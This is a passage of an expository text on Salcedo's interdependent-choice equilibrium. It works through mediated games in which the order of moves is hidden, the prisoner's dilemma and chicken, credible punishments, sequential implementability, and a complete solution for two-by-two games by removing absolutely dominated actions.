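Player 1 is told to stay silent with probability 0.9. Obeying contributes 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.4 to his expected payoff. If he always confesses instead, he gets 1 when he is first and both were meant to be silent, 4 when he is second and both were meant to be silent, and 1 when player 2 was meant to confess. That contributes 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1, so he obeys. He also obeys when told to confess, because confessing is better for him against either action and staying silent would bring no reward. The game is the same for player 2, so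 the target passes.

The sucker's payoff matters here because a suspect told to stay silent might get it. If B were −4 instead of 0, obeying would contribute only 2.0 to player 1's payoff, and the target would fail with this order. Changing the order would not help, since any change that helped one suspect would hurt the other.

One might expect suspects who are too tempted for certain cooperation to manage it some of the time. They cannot. Take the third row of the table, with B = −10. Let c₁ be the probability that both stay silent with player 1 going first, c₂ the probability that both stay silent with player 2 going first, and s₁ and s₂ the probabilities that only player 1 or only player 2 stays silent. The inequalities for the recommendation to stay silent are

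5c₁ − 6c₂ − 10s₁ ≥ 0 and 5c₂ − 6c₁ − 10s₂ ≥ 0.

Adding them gives −(c₁ + c₂) − 10(s₁ + s₂) ≥ 0. Probabilities cannot be negative, so all four must be zero, and both suspects confess for certain. A similar calculation works whenever r₁r₂ is greater than 1. Raising the temptation from 10 to 11 therefore takes the suspects from certain cooperation to no cooperation.

### Interrogations without a lawyer

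The information that supports cooperation can also arise without anyone intending it. Salcedo imagines a prosecutor who visits the suspects in separate cells. Each suspect thinks he is equally likely to be visited first or second. The prosecutor always claims that the accomplice has confessed, and the suspects believe her only when she produces a signed confession. As with the lawyer's silence, a suspect who sees no signed confession can't tell whether he is first, or second after an accomplice who kept quiet.

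In another version, the prosecutor is inexperienced and badly needs a confession. She is visibly nervous until she gets one and confident afterwards. The suspects ignore what she says and watch her face.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the suspects could stay silent even though they are in separate cells. An outsider who knew only about the separate cells might assume that the suspects chose independently and wrongly conclude that both must confess.

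Nishihara's *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma* (1997) also requires a condition on the payoffs to get cooperation from a hidden order of moves. His *Stability of the cooperative equilibrium in N-person prisoners' dilemma with sequential moves* (1999) examines whether the cooperative equilibrium survives slight mistakes and deviations by coalitions.

Some evidence suggests that people care about the order of moves even when equilibrium theory gives them no reason to. Salcedo cites experiments by Amnon Rapoport in 1997 and by Muller and Sadanand in 2003 that compared games with different orders of play in which nobody could see earlier moves. An unseen move cannot influence a later one, so the games had the same equilibria, yet first and second movers behaved differently. One explanation is that the subjects were not sure the choices were independent. If so, an analyst who uses the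 test should be careful about assuming that people share the analyst's view of what later movers can react to.

### Why no other mechanism reaches more

By Salcedo's first theorem, the Nash implementable distributions are exactly the interdependent-choice equilibria. A designer therefore can't implement any other distributions by using something more elaborate than the mediated games the test has covered so far.

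It is easy to show that the inequalities are sufficient. A mediated game is an extensive-form mechanism, because each player chooses freely from his full set of actions when the mediator visits him. If the inequalities hold, obeying the mediator is a Nash equilibrium that produces the target.

The other direction starts from any Nash equilibrium of any extensive-form mechanism, which may include delays, signals, partial leaks about earlier moves, or anything else the definition allows. A player who takes an action x on path may do so at several information sets. At each of them, he could have chosen any alternative x′ instead, because his final choice always comes at a pivotal point, where all his actions are available. Since he is playing a Nash equilibrium, x′ cannot give him a higher expected payoff there than x does.

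We can split each of these information sets into the points where the other player's action is already settled and the points where it is still open. The player cannot affect which kind of point he is at. If the other player's action is settled, switching to x′ leaves it unchanged, so he gets the payoff in the table for x′ against that action. If it is open, x′ yields at least w₁(x′), the worst payoff it can bring, however the other player reacts. So the original equilibrium gives an inequality at each information set, with the mediated game's punishment as a lower bound on the deviator's payoff.

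The inequality for x and x′ in the mediated game is the sum of these inequalities, each weighted by the probability of reaching its information set and choosing x there. For each profile, m₁ is the probability that it arises in the original game with player 1 settling his action first, and m₂ is the same probability with player 2 settling first. The weights m₁ and m₂ are consistent for the two players because exactly one player settles his action first in every play.

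The key step is adding the inequalities. The original mechanism required an inequality to hold at every information set where the player took x, but the mediated game requires only their weighted sum to hold, because a player who knows less has fewer ways to tailor his deviations to circumstances.

For example, suppose the suspects with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 also hear a rumour about the order, which is right 60% of the time. If a suspect hears that he is probably first, confessing gives him 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. If he hears that he is probably second, it gives him 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8. Staying silent gives him 3, so he stays silent in both cases. Without the rumour, he makes only one comparison, in which confessing gives him the average of 2.2 and 2.8, or 2.5. An average of two numbers below 3 is also below 3, so he still stays silent.

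The reverse doesn't hold. If the rumour is right 75% of the time, a suspect who hears that he is probably second expects 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25 from confessing, so he confesses, although he would have stayed silent without the rumour.

The mediated game copies the original mechanism only on path. Off path, it replaces the players' behavior with the harshest available punishment. This is harmless under Nash equilibrium, since a harsher punishment only makes deviations less attractive, but the original mechanism may have used milder punishments that players were willing to carry out.

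Aumann, Forges and Myerson used similar arguments to prove their results on correlated and communication-based equilibria. They replaced a complicated source of information with a mediator who tells each player only what to do. Salcedo's theorem is new in that the mediator also controls the timing.

The theorem makes a failed test conclusive. If the suspects' temptation payoff is 11, as in the third row of the table, and records show that they stayed silent, no arrangement of cells, visits and leaks could make their silence an equilibrium outcome.

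### More than correlated equilibrium

Every correlated equilibrium is an interdependent-choice equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, if a player switches from x to x′, the others play the same actions as if he had obeyed. The same is true in the mediated game if he moves second, but if he moves first he gets w₁(x′), which is never more than x′ would have given him against those actions. So if he obeys without the threat of punishment, he also obeys with it, whatever the order of moves.

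The game of chicken shows how much the threat can add. In a correlated equilibrium, both drivers can get at most 5.25 each. The mediator achieves this by telling both to swerve half the time and telling just one, chosen with equal probability, to swerve the other half. If he told both to swerve more often, a driver told to swerve would be so confident that the other was swerving too that he would go straight.

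In the mediated game, both drivers can always swerve and get 6 each. A driver who goes straight instead gets 7 if he moves second and 0 if he moves first, because the other driver then goes straight too. If a fair coin decides who moves first, going straight gives him 3.5 on average, so he does better by swerving. Both drivers are also willing to swerve if a given driver moves first with any probability p between 1/7 and 6/7. The punishment for going straight is a crash, and this test does not check whether the second driver would be willing to cause one.

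### Less than individual rationality

A condition called *individual rationality* also limits how large the set can be. In any interdependent-choice equilibrium, a player must get at least the payoff he can guarantee himself by ignoring his recommendations and taking the action whose worst payoff is highest. This payoff is 2 in chicken, from swerving, and b in the prisoner's dilemma, from confessing.

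The guarantee has to come from a single action, because a player who moves first cannot count on hiding the result of a random choice. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. When they choose simultaneously, player 1 can guarantee breaking even on average by tossing his coin. If he must move first in full view, player 2 always shows the opposite side and player 1 always loses 1. This outcome is an equilibrium of a permitted mechanism, so player 1 cannot rely on the break-even average he could get by randomizing in simultaneous play.

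Individual rationality is necessary but not sufficient for a target to be implementable. One reason is that a player compares his payoff with the guarantee after every recommendation, not just on average. In the game with T, M and B, the lottery gave player 1 an average of 3, which is above his guarantee of 2, but it gave him less than 2 when he had to play B.

The other reason is that someone always moves last. In a repeated game, the other players can later punish a deviation, and the folk theorems show that almost any individually rational outcome is possible when players are patient. In a single interaction, the last mover deviates after everyone else has acted irrevocably, so no one can punish him. Hiding the order helps by making each player worry that he might not be last, but it only spreads the risk of punishment among the players, since making player 1 more likely to go first makes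 player 2 less likely to.

This is why mutual silence fails when the temptation payoff is 11, even though 5 each is better than the 0 that a suspect can guarantee himself by confessing. As the temptation payoff grows, each suspect needs to be closer to certain that he moves first. If it were a million, with g = 5 and b = 0, each would need to believe that he moves first with probability at least 0.999995.

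Some older models avoid this limit by letting every player reason as if he moved first. In *conjectural variations equilibrium*, for instance, each player expects the others to react to his choice. Two suspects who both reasoned this way would stay silent whenever g exceeds b, however large the temptation. Salcedo's objection to Rapoport applies here too, since only one of two players can move first.

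## Checking that every punishment is optimal where it is made

The Nash test allows the mediator to ask for any punishment, on the assumption that the punisher will carry it out. Because of that assumption, a target in the game below passes the test even though no rational players would produce it.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: U | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Player 1: D | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

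Suppose player 2 moves first and player 1 sees his move. Player 1 plans to answer L with U and R with D. Player 2 then gets 2 from L and 0 from R, so he plays L, and player 1 gets 4, his highest payoff in the table. Neither can gain by changing his strategy, so (U, L) is Nash implementable.

But if player 2 played R anyway, player 1 would choose U, which gives him 3, over D, which gives him 1. Player 2 anticipates this, so he plays R and gets 3.

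Player 1's threat to play D is not credible under any order of moves, no matter which moves are hidden. He gets at most 2 from D and at least 3 from U, so he prefers U whenever he moves, whatever he thinks player 2 has done or will do. Player 2 knows this and plays R, so (U, R) is the only sequentially implementable distribution, although every lottery over (U, L) and (U, R) passes the Nash test.

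The mistake is in the value of w₂(R), player 2's payoff from R when player 1 punishes it as harshly as possible. The Nash test sets w₂(R) to 0, which is player 2's payoff if player 1 plays D. If player 1 always plays U, w₂(R) is 3. Player 2 then expects 3 from R whether he moves first or second, and only 2 from L, so the test's inequality fails for every order.

The inequalities therefore keep their form when punishments have to be credible, but the worst punishment comes from a smaller set. Salcedo defines interdependent-choice equilibrium relative to such a set of credible threats. In larger games, finding such a set requires an elimination procedure.

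Salcedo also mentions models in which people enjoy punishing those who deviate. If player 1 got more than 2 units of satisfaction from punishing R, he would play D. But then the table would not describe his preferences, and the designer should correct it before testing anything.

### What the punisher knows

In a mediated game, a player hears only the name of the action recommended to him. When he hears it, the other player may not have moved yet, may have moved and obeyed, or may have moved and disobeyed, in which case the recommendation is a punishment. Whether he follows the recommendation depends on how likely he thinks each case is.

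In a two-player game, the mediator can punish a player's refusal only if the other player hasn't moved yet. A player who knows that he is punishing a deviation also knows that he moves last, so he can refuse without consequences. He will therefore carry out the punishment only if it is his best reply to the deviation he thinks he is punishing.

The mediator can avoid this difficulty if he also recommends the punishing action on path, as he does with "go straight" in Aumann's lottery for chicken. A driver told to go straight expects the other to swerve, so he obeys. If the other driver has disobeyed and gone straight, they crash. The punisher would have swerved if he had known, but sequential rationality requires only that his action be optimal given his beliefs.

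If every punishing recommendation also occurs on path, the Nash inequalities already cover every information set, so the punishments need no separate check. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) prove a related result in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*: if the order of moves is fixed and no player can ever be certain that another has deviated, a Nash equilibrium outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome.

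A threat that is never carried out on the equilibrium path can still be credible if carrying it out is a best reply to a deviation that the punisher may believe has occurred. When the target is mutual silence, a suspect who hears "confess" knows that his accomplice has confessed, and confessing is then his best reply.

The punisher's belief doesn't have to be true. In the version of chicken where player 1 moves first and can also turn back, player 2 hears a bell whenever player 1 does anything but swerve. Suppose player 2 prefers to go straight if player 1 turns back. Player 2 can then plan to go straight even if he hears the bell, because he may believe that player 1 has turned back. Given this plan, player 1 gets 2 from swerving, 1 from turning back and 0 from going straight, so he swerves. If player 2 could see player 1 coming at him instead of only hearing the bell, the same threat would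 be empty.

Sequential equilibrium allows this belief because it doesn't restrict which mistakes are more likely. So the designer can choose both the order of moves and, within limits, what players will believe after a surprise. Salcedo illustrates this with *The Godfather*. Vito Corleone offers his rivals a truce and warns them that if his son has an accident, even a lightning strike, he will blame some of the people in the room. If they accept that he would really believe this, his threat of revenge becomes credible.

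Finally, the designer can take a punishment from another implementable distribution in which players take that action on path. Before play, the mediator secretly picks a game at random, running the mediated game for the target with probability 1 − ε and the other one with probability ε. The players know ε but not which game was picked. If a player hears a recommendation that occurs on path only in the other game, he concludes that he is in that game and obeys. For a recommendation that occurs on path in both games, his incentive inequality is a weighted sum of two inequalities that already hold. The outcome differs from the target with probability at most ε, which the designer can make as small as he likes.

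### Getting both drivers to swerve

In the game of chicken, the target in which both drivers always swerve easily passes the Nash test. Salcedo uses this target to show what requiring credibility adds to that test, though he presents the same payoffs as a choice between working and shirking in a joint venture.

If the mediator never makes a mistake, he says "swerve" unless somebody has already gone straight. A driver who hears "go straight" therefore knows that the other driver has gone straight. He would get 0 from obeying and 2 from swerving, so he swerves. The other driver can then get 7 by going straight, whether he moves first or second, so the arrangement fails.

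Going straight is the best reply to a driver who swerves, so believing that the other driver swerves would justify the punishment. But the punisher cannot hold this belief, because his information set contains no point where the other driver swerves, and any repair has to add such a point.

One repair is to let the players blame the mediator. Suppose the mediator chooses the wrong cell with probability ε, telling only player 1 to go straight half of those times and only player 2 the other half. Suppose also that each driver disobeys by mistake with probability ε², and a fair coin decides the order. Player 2 may then be told to go straight either because the mediator made a mistake, which has probability ε/2, or because player 1 moved first and disobeyed, which has probability of about ε²/2. When he hears "go straight", he assigns a probability of about 1/(1 + ε) to the mediator's mistake,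 which tends to one as ε shrinks. He therefore expects player 1 to swerve, or to have swerved already, and goes straight. Player 1 expects this reaction, so he doesn't risk going straight. In the limit, nobody makes mistakes and both drivers swerve for certain.

The other repair is to change the target slightly, so that "go straight" occurs on path. In the new target, both drivers swerve with probability 98%, player 1 alone goes straight with probability 1%, and player 2 alone goes straight with probability 1%. The table shows how much each recommendation contributes to a driver's expected payoff when a fair coin decides the order.

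| Recommendation | If he obeys | If he disobeys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swerve | 0.98 × 6 + 0.01 × 2 = 5.90 | 0.49 × 7 = 3.43 |
| Go straight | 0.01 × 7 = 0.07 | 0.005 × 2 + 0.005 × 6 = 0.04 |

Obeying the mediator is better than either deviation. A driver who goes straight when he should swerve gets 7 only if he moves second and the mediator meant both to swerve, which has probability 0.49. Otherwise they crash and he gets 0. A driver who swerves when he should go straight gets 6 if he moves second. If he moves first, the mediator punishes him by telling the other driver to go straight, and he gets 2.

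Each driver now hears "go straight" 1% of the time when everyone obeys, so Bayes' rule determines his belief when he hears it, without assuming that the mediator made a mistake. Each driver gets 5.97 on average, close to the 6 he would get if both always swerved and well above 5.25, the most that a correlated equilibrium can give both drivers.

In theory, the designer can make the two 1% shares as small as he likes, because mistakes in sequential equilibrium are vanishingly rare. With real drivers, the shares have to be large enough to outweigh real mistakes. If each driver disobeyed by accident more than about 3% of the time, a driver told to "go straight" would do better to swerve, because the instruction would too often be a punishment. For people like the subjects in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, who ignored a quarter or more of their recommendations, 1% would be far too small.

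The designer can also put the whole 2% on the cell in which only player 2 goes straight. Player 1 is then never told to go straight on path, but the threat against player 2 still works. The mediator would tell player 1 to go straight if player 2 either went straight when he should have swerved or swerved when he should have gone straight. Player 1 may believe that player 2 swerved by mistake, and then going straight is his best reply. Salcedo notes that mutual swerving with certainty is the only interdependent-choice equilibrium of chicken that fails in its own mediated game.

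### Replacing the mediator's mistake with a horn

Salcedo adds that a more complicated mechanism can make both drivers swerve for certain without any mistakes by the mediator. He doesn't describe one, but giving the drivers a horn is enough.

Suppose each driver can swerve quietly, swerve while sounding his horn, or go straight. A fair coin decides who moves first, and neither driver sees the result. The second driver hears a bell if the first sounded his horn or went straight, but he cannot tell which. A driver who hears no bell is supposed to swerve quietly, and a driver who hears it is supposed to go straight.

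A driver who hears the bell may believe that the other driver swerved and sounded his horn by mistake, so he is willing to go straight. A driver who hears nothing could be first or second. He gets 6 from swerving quietly. Swerving and sounding the horn gives him (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average, because the other driver goes straight if he hears the bell. Going straight gives him (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5 on average. So he swerves quietly, and nobody hears the bell.

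The belief is also fairly reasonable, since sounding the horn by mistake lowers a driver's payoff less than going straight by mistake. Extra signals like this did not change which outcome distributions a designer could reach under Nash equilibrium, but here the horn matters because it gives the punisher another possible explanation for what he observed. This works only if the payoffs give a driver nothing to gain from sounding his horn, since otherwise he would do it on purpose.

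### When the Nash test is enough

Salcedo proves that if no player has a strictly dominated action, every target that passes the Nash test can also be reached with credible punishments. In the many games that meet this condition, the designer needs only the Nash test and doesn't have to look for repairs one by one.

The proof relies on the standard result that an action is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best reply to any belief about what the opponents do. So if no action is strictly dominated, every punishment is a best reply to some belief. As before, the mediator runs the target's game together with a second game that he chooses with very small probability. The players agree that mistakes are far more likely in the second game than in the first. A player who hears a recommendation that never occurs on path therefore concludes that he is in the second game, and that the other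 player has made whichever mistake makes the recommended action a best reply.

Chicken meets the condition, since going straight is the best reply to swerving and vice versa. Matching pennies also meets it. The game with U and D does not, because U dominates D.

A target can be sequentially implementable even when the condition fails. In the prisoner's dilemma, silence is strictly dominated, but the punishment is confession, which a suspect is always willing to carry out when he moves last. Cooperation with certainty is therefore sequentially implementable whenever it passes the Nash test. For tables with two actions per player, there is a complete answer that depends on absolute dominance instead.

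With two players, the result is exact only if chance or the mediator can make mistakes, that is, has available moves that it takes with probability zero in equilibrium. If neither can, Salcedo guarantees only that some sequentially implementable distribution lies as close to the target as the designer wants. The horn shows that a designer can sometimes do better than this. With three or more players, the result is exact without such mistakes, presumably because a player who gets a surprising recommendation can blame it on a third player.

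For most purposes, the difference between exact and approximate implementation is unimportant. A designer who wants both drivers to swerve will hardly mind if one goes straight once in a million trips, and an insurer with a finite set of accident records could not tell the two cases apart.

### Whether players should be able to blame the mediator

The dispute about the mediator's mistakes concerns what players believe after an event that should not have happened. Kreps and Wilson assumed that chance gives positive probability to all its moves, and said they did so for simplicity. Salcedo knows of no good argument for keeping the assumption. A player who follows his equilibrium strategy knows that the others cannot gain by deviating, so he has no particular reason to suspect them, and it seems reasonable for him to attribute the event to chance.

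Salcedo gives the example of a wife who finds unfamiliar lingerie in the laundry. Her husband may be having an affair and may have carelessly brought the evidence home. But if she trusts him, she is more likely to look for an unlikely accident that explains it. Salcedo concedes that a suspicious wife would conclude that her husband is having an affair, and that the assumption suits some relationships better than others.

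In chicken, player 2 can be right either to trust player 1 or to suspect him. If player 2 blames the mediator and goes straight, player 1 cannot gain by deviating, which justifies the trust. If player 2 suspects player 1 and swerves, player 1 gains by going straight, which justifies the suspicion. The designer cannot tell from the payoff table which of the two he will get. He has to know something about the drivers, or avoid the question by using the 2% lottery or the horn.

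Sugaya and Wolitzky treat the mediator like any other player, who can make a mistake at each of his information sets. One of their examples shows how much a threat can then depend on the mediator's mistakes. Player 1 chooses A, B or C and then privately sees a signal, n or p, each with probability one half. The mediator also acts in this game, choosing A or B. Player 1 gains 1 if their choices differ, but loses 3 if he chose C. Player 2 sees only whether the choices differ, and can then punish player 1. Punishment lowers player 1's payoff by 1. It also lowers player 2's payoff by 1, unless player 1 chose C and saw p.

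In the target outcome, player 1 and the mediator both choose A half the time and both choose B the other half, and player 2 never punishes. The mediator tells player 1 which action to take and then takes the same one. To stop player 1 from switching, the mediator tells player 2 to punish whenever the choices differ. But player 2 will punish only if he is certain that player 1 chose C and saw p.

Only player 1 could tell the mediator that the signal was p. If player 1 had chosen C by mistake, he would report whatever made punishment least likely, so player 2 cannot conclude from the mediator's request that the signal was p. Player 2 gives p a probability of at most one half, so he refuses to punish.

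Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this with an extra message, a "free pass", by which the mediator promises player 1 that he will not be punished whatever he reports, so player 1 has no reason to lie. The mediator never sends it on path. When player 2 hears "punish", he can believe that the mediator sent a free pass by mistake, that player 1 then chose C by mistake and honestly reported p, and that the mediator broke his promise by mistake. If each mistake has probability 1/k, all three together have a probability of order 1/k³. An ordinary deviation by player 1 has probability 1/k⁴, so as k grows, player 2 becomes certain that the three mistakes occurred.

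This satisfies the definition of sequential equilibrium, but it requires player 2 to believe that three mistakes in a row are much more likely than one, even though player 1 had an obvious motive to deviate. That is far harder to accept than a player in chicken blaming the mediator for a single mistake.

Ruling out the mediator's mistakes can undermine the *revelation principle*, which lets a designer consider only mediators who collect the players' information and recommend actions, instead of searching through every system of messages. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), in a draft of *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, report a 2007 result by Dino Gerardi and Roger Myerson that the principle fails for sequential equilibrium when the mediator cannot err. Even with errors, it holds only in part. The designer can use simple recommendations to work out which outcomes are possible, but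 may need an extra message, such as the free pass, to produce them. The failure without errors is a good reason for theorists to allow them, but it is not evidence that real players would blame the mediator.

In chicken, the designer can replace the mediator's mistakes with a small deliberate lottery. He cannot do the same with the free pass. If the mediator broke his promise with any fixed positive probability, a player who had chosen C and seen p would gain by lying about it, and player 2 would again have no reason to punish.

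## Solving games with two players and two actions completely

When two players have two actions each, a designer can use absolute dominance to work out every sequentially implementable distribution by hand. Strict dominance is not enough to rule out an action. Silence in the prisoner's dilemma is strictly dominated, but a mediator can still get a suspect to stay silent. In the game with actions U and D, D is also strictly dominated, but nobody can get player 1 to choose it because it is absolutely dominated.

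### Choosing when the other player may react

An action is *rationalizable*, in the usual sense, if it is a best reply to some belief about the other player's action, where the other player's possible actions are also best replies to such beliefs, and so on. The belief is a single distribution, so it does not depend on the player's own action.

Salcedo replaces the belief with a *conjecture*, which assigns a separate distribution over the other player's actions to each action the player might take. For example, a suspect may expect his accomplice to stay silent if he stays silent, and to confess if he confesses. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, he then expects 3 from silence and 1 from confession, so silence is his best choice. An action is *counterfactually rationalizable* if it belongs to a set of actions for both players in which each action is a best choice under some conjecture that uses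 only the other player's actions in the set.

These are exactly the actions that remain after repeatedly removing absolutely dominated ones. An action x′ absolutely dominates x if the worst payoff from x′ is above the best payoff from x, in which case no conjecture can make x the better choice. If no action absolutely dominates x, the worst payoff from each alternative is no higher than the best payoff from x. The player can then conjecture that the other will react to x in the most favourable way and to each alternative in the least favourable way, which makes x a best choice.

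Silence survives because a suspect's best payoff from staying silent is 3, which exceeds the worst payoff from confessing, 1. D does not survive, since it yields at most 2 while U yields at least 3.

Here an action needs to be compared only with other single actions, whereas ordinary strict dominance also compares it with mixtures. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies can also pay 0.5 to stay out. Tossing his coin breaks even on average against either side of player 2's coin, so it strictly dominates staying out. But player 1 may conjecture that player 2 will see his coin and show the opposite side. Heads, tails and any mixture of them would then lose 1, so he stays out.

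This makes the removal easy. For each player, we find the action whose worst payoff is highest and remove every action whose best payoff is below that worst payoff. We then repeat this with the remaining actions. The order of removal doesn't affect the result.

Halpern and Pass (2013) independently arrived at the same procedure in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* and give a game that needs many rounds. Two players each announce a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 yields exactly 1, and any other number yields at least 1.5, so both players drop 1. Once 1 is gone, 2 yields at most 2 and any larger number yields at least 2.5, so they drop 2. This continues until only k is left. With two actions per player, two rounds are always enough.

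Halpern and Pass call players *translucent* if they think that others may detect a change in their plans and respond to it. In their motivating example, two firms can cooperate or sue each other. Each firm discusses its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. Suppose that suing brings a reward of 2 and being sued costs 3. A firm that expects the other to learn of its lawsuit with probability ε, and to sue back, will cooperate if the expected loss of 3ε exceeds the reward of 2, which requires ε > 2/3.

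Both firms can hold this belief, but no extensive-form mechanism can make both beliefs correct. A firm can react only to a decision made before its own, so the two firms' probabilities of provoking a reaction cannot add up to more than one. Cooperation is therefore counterfactually rationalizable in this game but not implementable. The designer can find out which threats he may use by removing absolutely dominated actions, but he still has to check the incentive inequalities.

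### The result for two-by-two tables

Salcedo calls a two-by-two game *generic* if no player gets the same payoff in two different cells of the payoff table. He proves that in such a game, the sequentially implementable distributions are exactly the interdependent-choice equilibria whose threats are all counterfactually rationalizable actions.

1. Write down the best and worst payoff from each action.
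2. If one action is absolutely dominated, remove it. The player takes his other action, the opponent takes his best reply to it, and this is the only implementable outcome.
3. If no action is absolutely dominated, solve the inequalities of the Nash test, with every punishment allowed.

The second step is correct because a player never chooses an absolutely dominated action at any information set, whatever he believes. His opponent knows this, so on the path of play the opponent chooses the best reply to the remaining action, which is unique because there are no ties. Simultaneous play produces this outcome.

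Every sequentially implementable target passes the Nash test, so the third step is to show that every target that passes has credible punishments. We already know this for tables with no strictly dominated action, which leaves two cases.

Suppose first that only player 1 has a strictly dominated action. In the table below, U strictly dominates D, but D is not absolutely dominated because D can yield 3 and U can yield 1.

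| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: U | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1: D | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |

Player 1 would choose D if he expected player 2 to answer D with L and U with R. Player 2 would rather answer D with R and U with L, so the mediator has to hide player 1's action from him. In Salcedo's construction, the mediator nearly always recommends U and L. With a small probability ε, the mediator visits player 1 first and recommends D. If player 1 obeys, the mediator recommends L to player 2, who obeys because he is almost sure that player 1 has chosen U. If player 1 disobeys, the mediator recommends R to player 2. With the much smaller probability ε², the mediator recommends D to player 1 and R to player 2 whatever player 1 does, so that when player 2 hears R, he expects D and is willing to choose R.

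Player 1 therefore expects nearly 3 from D and about 1 from U when he hears "D", and he obeys. Since D now occurs on path, the mediator can also use it to punish player 2 in other games, by running this one with a small probability. (In some tables player 2's best replies already favour the dominated action, and player 1 can simply move first in full view.)

In the remaining case, both players have a strictly dominated action, and Salcedo's proof has a gap. He argues that every action can occur in some sequentially implementable distribution. But in a prisoner's dilemma where the temptation payoff is too high, the suspects do not stay silent in any equilibrium, even though silence is not absolutely dominated. Salcedo himself gives such a game, with payoffs of 9, 6, 5 and 2. His proof mistakenly has a second mover stay silent when confessing would give him a higher payoff and nobody is left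 to punish him.

The result still holds. In a prisoner's dilemma, the harshest punishment is confession, which is the punisher's dominant action, so it doesn't matter whether silence would be a credible threat. If the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, every action can occur. The following game shows how.

| | Player 2: X | Player 2: Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: X | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1: Y | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

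X is dominant for both players, and each gets his highest payoff when both choose X. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin to decide who moves first and recommends Y to that player. He then recommends X to the second player if the first obeyed, and Y if he did not. A player who hears "Y" believes that he is first. He chooses Y because it gives him 2, while X would give him only 1 because the other player would then choose Y. The second player would punish X in this way because he too would hear "Y" and believe that he was first. Each player gets 1.5 on average, half of what each would get if both ignored the mediator and chose X.

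A slightly more complicated lottery works when one player's payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma and the other's as in this game. As before, reaching some targets exactly requires a mediator who can make mistakes.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Let α(CC) be the probability that both suspects stay silent, α(CD) the probability that only player 1 stays silent, and α(DC) the probability that only player 2 does. Divide α(CC) into c₁, where player 1 goes first, and c₂, where player 2 goes first. With the payoffs G > g > b > B from before, the suspects obey the recommendation to stay silent if

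c₁(g − b) − c₂(G − g) − α(CD)(b − B) ≥ 0,

c₂(g − b) − c₁(G − g) − α(DC)(b − B) ≥ 0.

The order of moves makes no difference in the cells where only one suspect stays silent. The silent suspect gets B and would get b by confessing, whether they move first or second. As before, a suspect who is told to confess always obeys.

Adding the two inequalities removes the order of moves:

α(CC)(2g − b − G) ≥ [α(CD) + α(DC)](b − B).

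Every implementable distribution must satisfy this condition. It is also sufficient. Substituting c₂ = α(CC) − c₁ into player 1's inequality, and likewise for player 2, gives a minimum for each of c₁ and c₂:

c₁ ≥ [α(CC)(G − g) + α(CD)(b − B)]/(G − b),

c₂ ≥ [α(CC)(G − g) + α(DC)(b − B)]/(G − b).

The condition holds exactly when these two minimums add up to at most α(CC), and the mediator can then choose an order that satisfies both suspects.

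With g = 3, b = 1, G = 4 and B = 0, both bracketed payoff terms equal 1, so the condition is α(CC) ≥ α(CD) + α(DC). Both suspects staying silent must be at least as likely as exactly one confessing. The condition does not restrict the probability that both confess. An analyst with records from many such interrogations could reject equilibrium play if exactly one suspect confessed more often than both stayed silent, without knowing who went first or what either suspect knew.

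The set of reachable outcome distributions has four corners. In one, both suspects always stay silent, and in another, both always confess. In each of the other two, both stay silent half the time and the same suspect confesses alone the other half. That suspect gets 3.5 on average, more than he would get if both always stayed silent, and his accomplice gets 1.5. To keep the accomplice silent, the mediator has to visit him first in two thirds of the cases where both are meant to stay silent.

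Other payoffs can make the set much smaller. If the payoffs are 10, 5, 0 and −10, then 2g − b − G is zero, so it is impossible for only one suspect to stay silent, and only lotteries between mutual silence and mutual confession are possible. If 2g − b − G is negative, both suspects always confess.

None of this depends on special beliefs or on mistakes by the mediator. The only punishment is confession, and a suspect who moves last is always willing to confess. If a suspect moves first and refuses to confess, the mediator will have the accomplice confess, which leaves the first suspect with B, his lowest payoff. Confessing is therefore optimal whatever he believes, and the mediated game produces each of these distributions exactly.

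### Chicken

No action in chicken is absolutely dominated, since going straight can yield 7 or 0 and swerving 6 or 2. Let s be the probability that both drivers swerve, x the probability that only player 1 goes straight, y the probability that only player 2 does, and k the probability of a crash. A subscript 1 or 2 shows who moves first. Player 1 obeys "swerve" and "go straight", respectively, if

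6s₁ − s₂ + 2y ≥ 0 and 5x₁ + x₂ − 2k ≥ 0.

The first inequality holds for any target if a fair coin decides the order when both are meant to swerve. The second is easiest to satisfy if player 1 always moves first when only he is meant to go straight. If he swerved instead, the mediator would tell player 2 to go straight, and player 1 would get 2 rather than 7. Player 2's inequalities are the same with the roles reversed. A distribution is therefore implementable exactly when

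k ≤ 5x/2 and k ≤ 5y/2.

Correlated equilibrium requires k ≤ x/2, k ≤ y/2, s ≤ 2x and s ≤ 2y. So sequential play removes the limit on how often both drivers can swerve and allows five times as many crashes for given x and y.

Sequential play raises the best payoff that both drivers can get together from 5.25 to 6 and lowers the worst from 3.6 to 2. In the worst correlated equilibrium, the drivers crash 20% of the time and each goes straight alone 40% of the time. In the worst sequential one, they crash with probability 5/9 and each goes straight alone with probability 2/9. A driver told to go straight in the sequential case will probably crash, but swerving would earn him only 2, because either the other driver is already going straight or the mediator would tell him to. Obeying also earns him 2 on average. Both recommendations occur on path, so the threats need no further justification.

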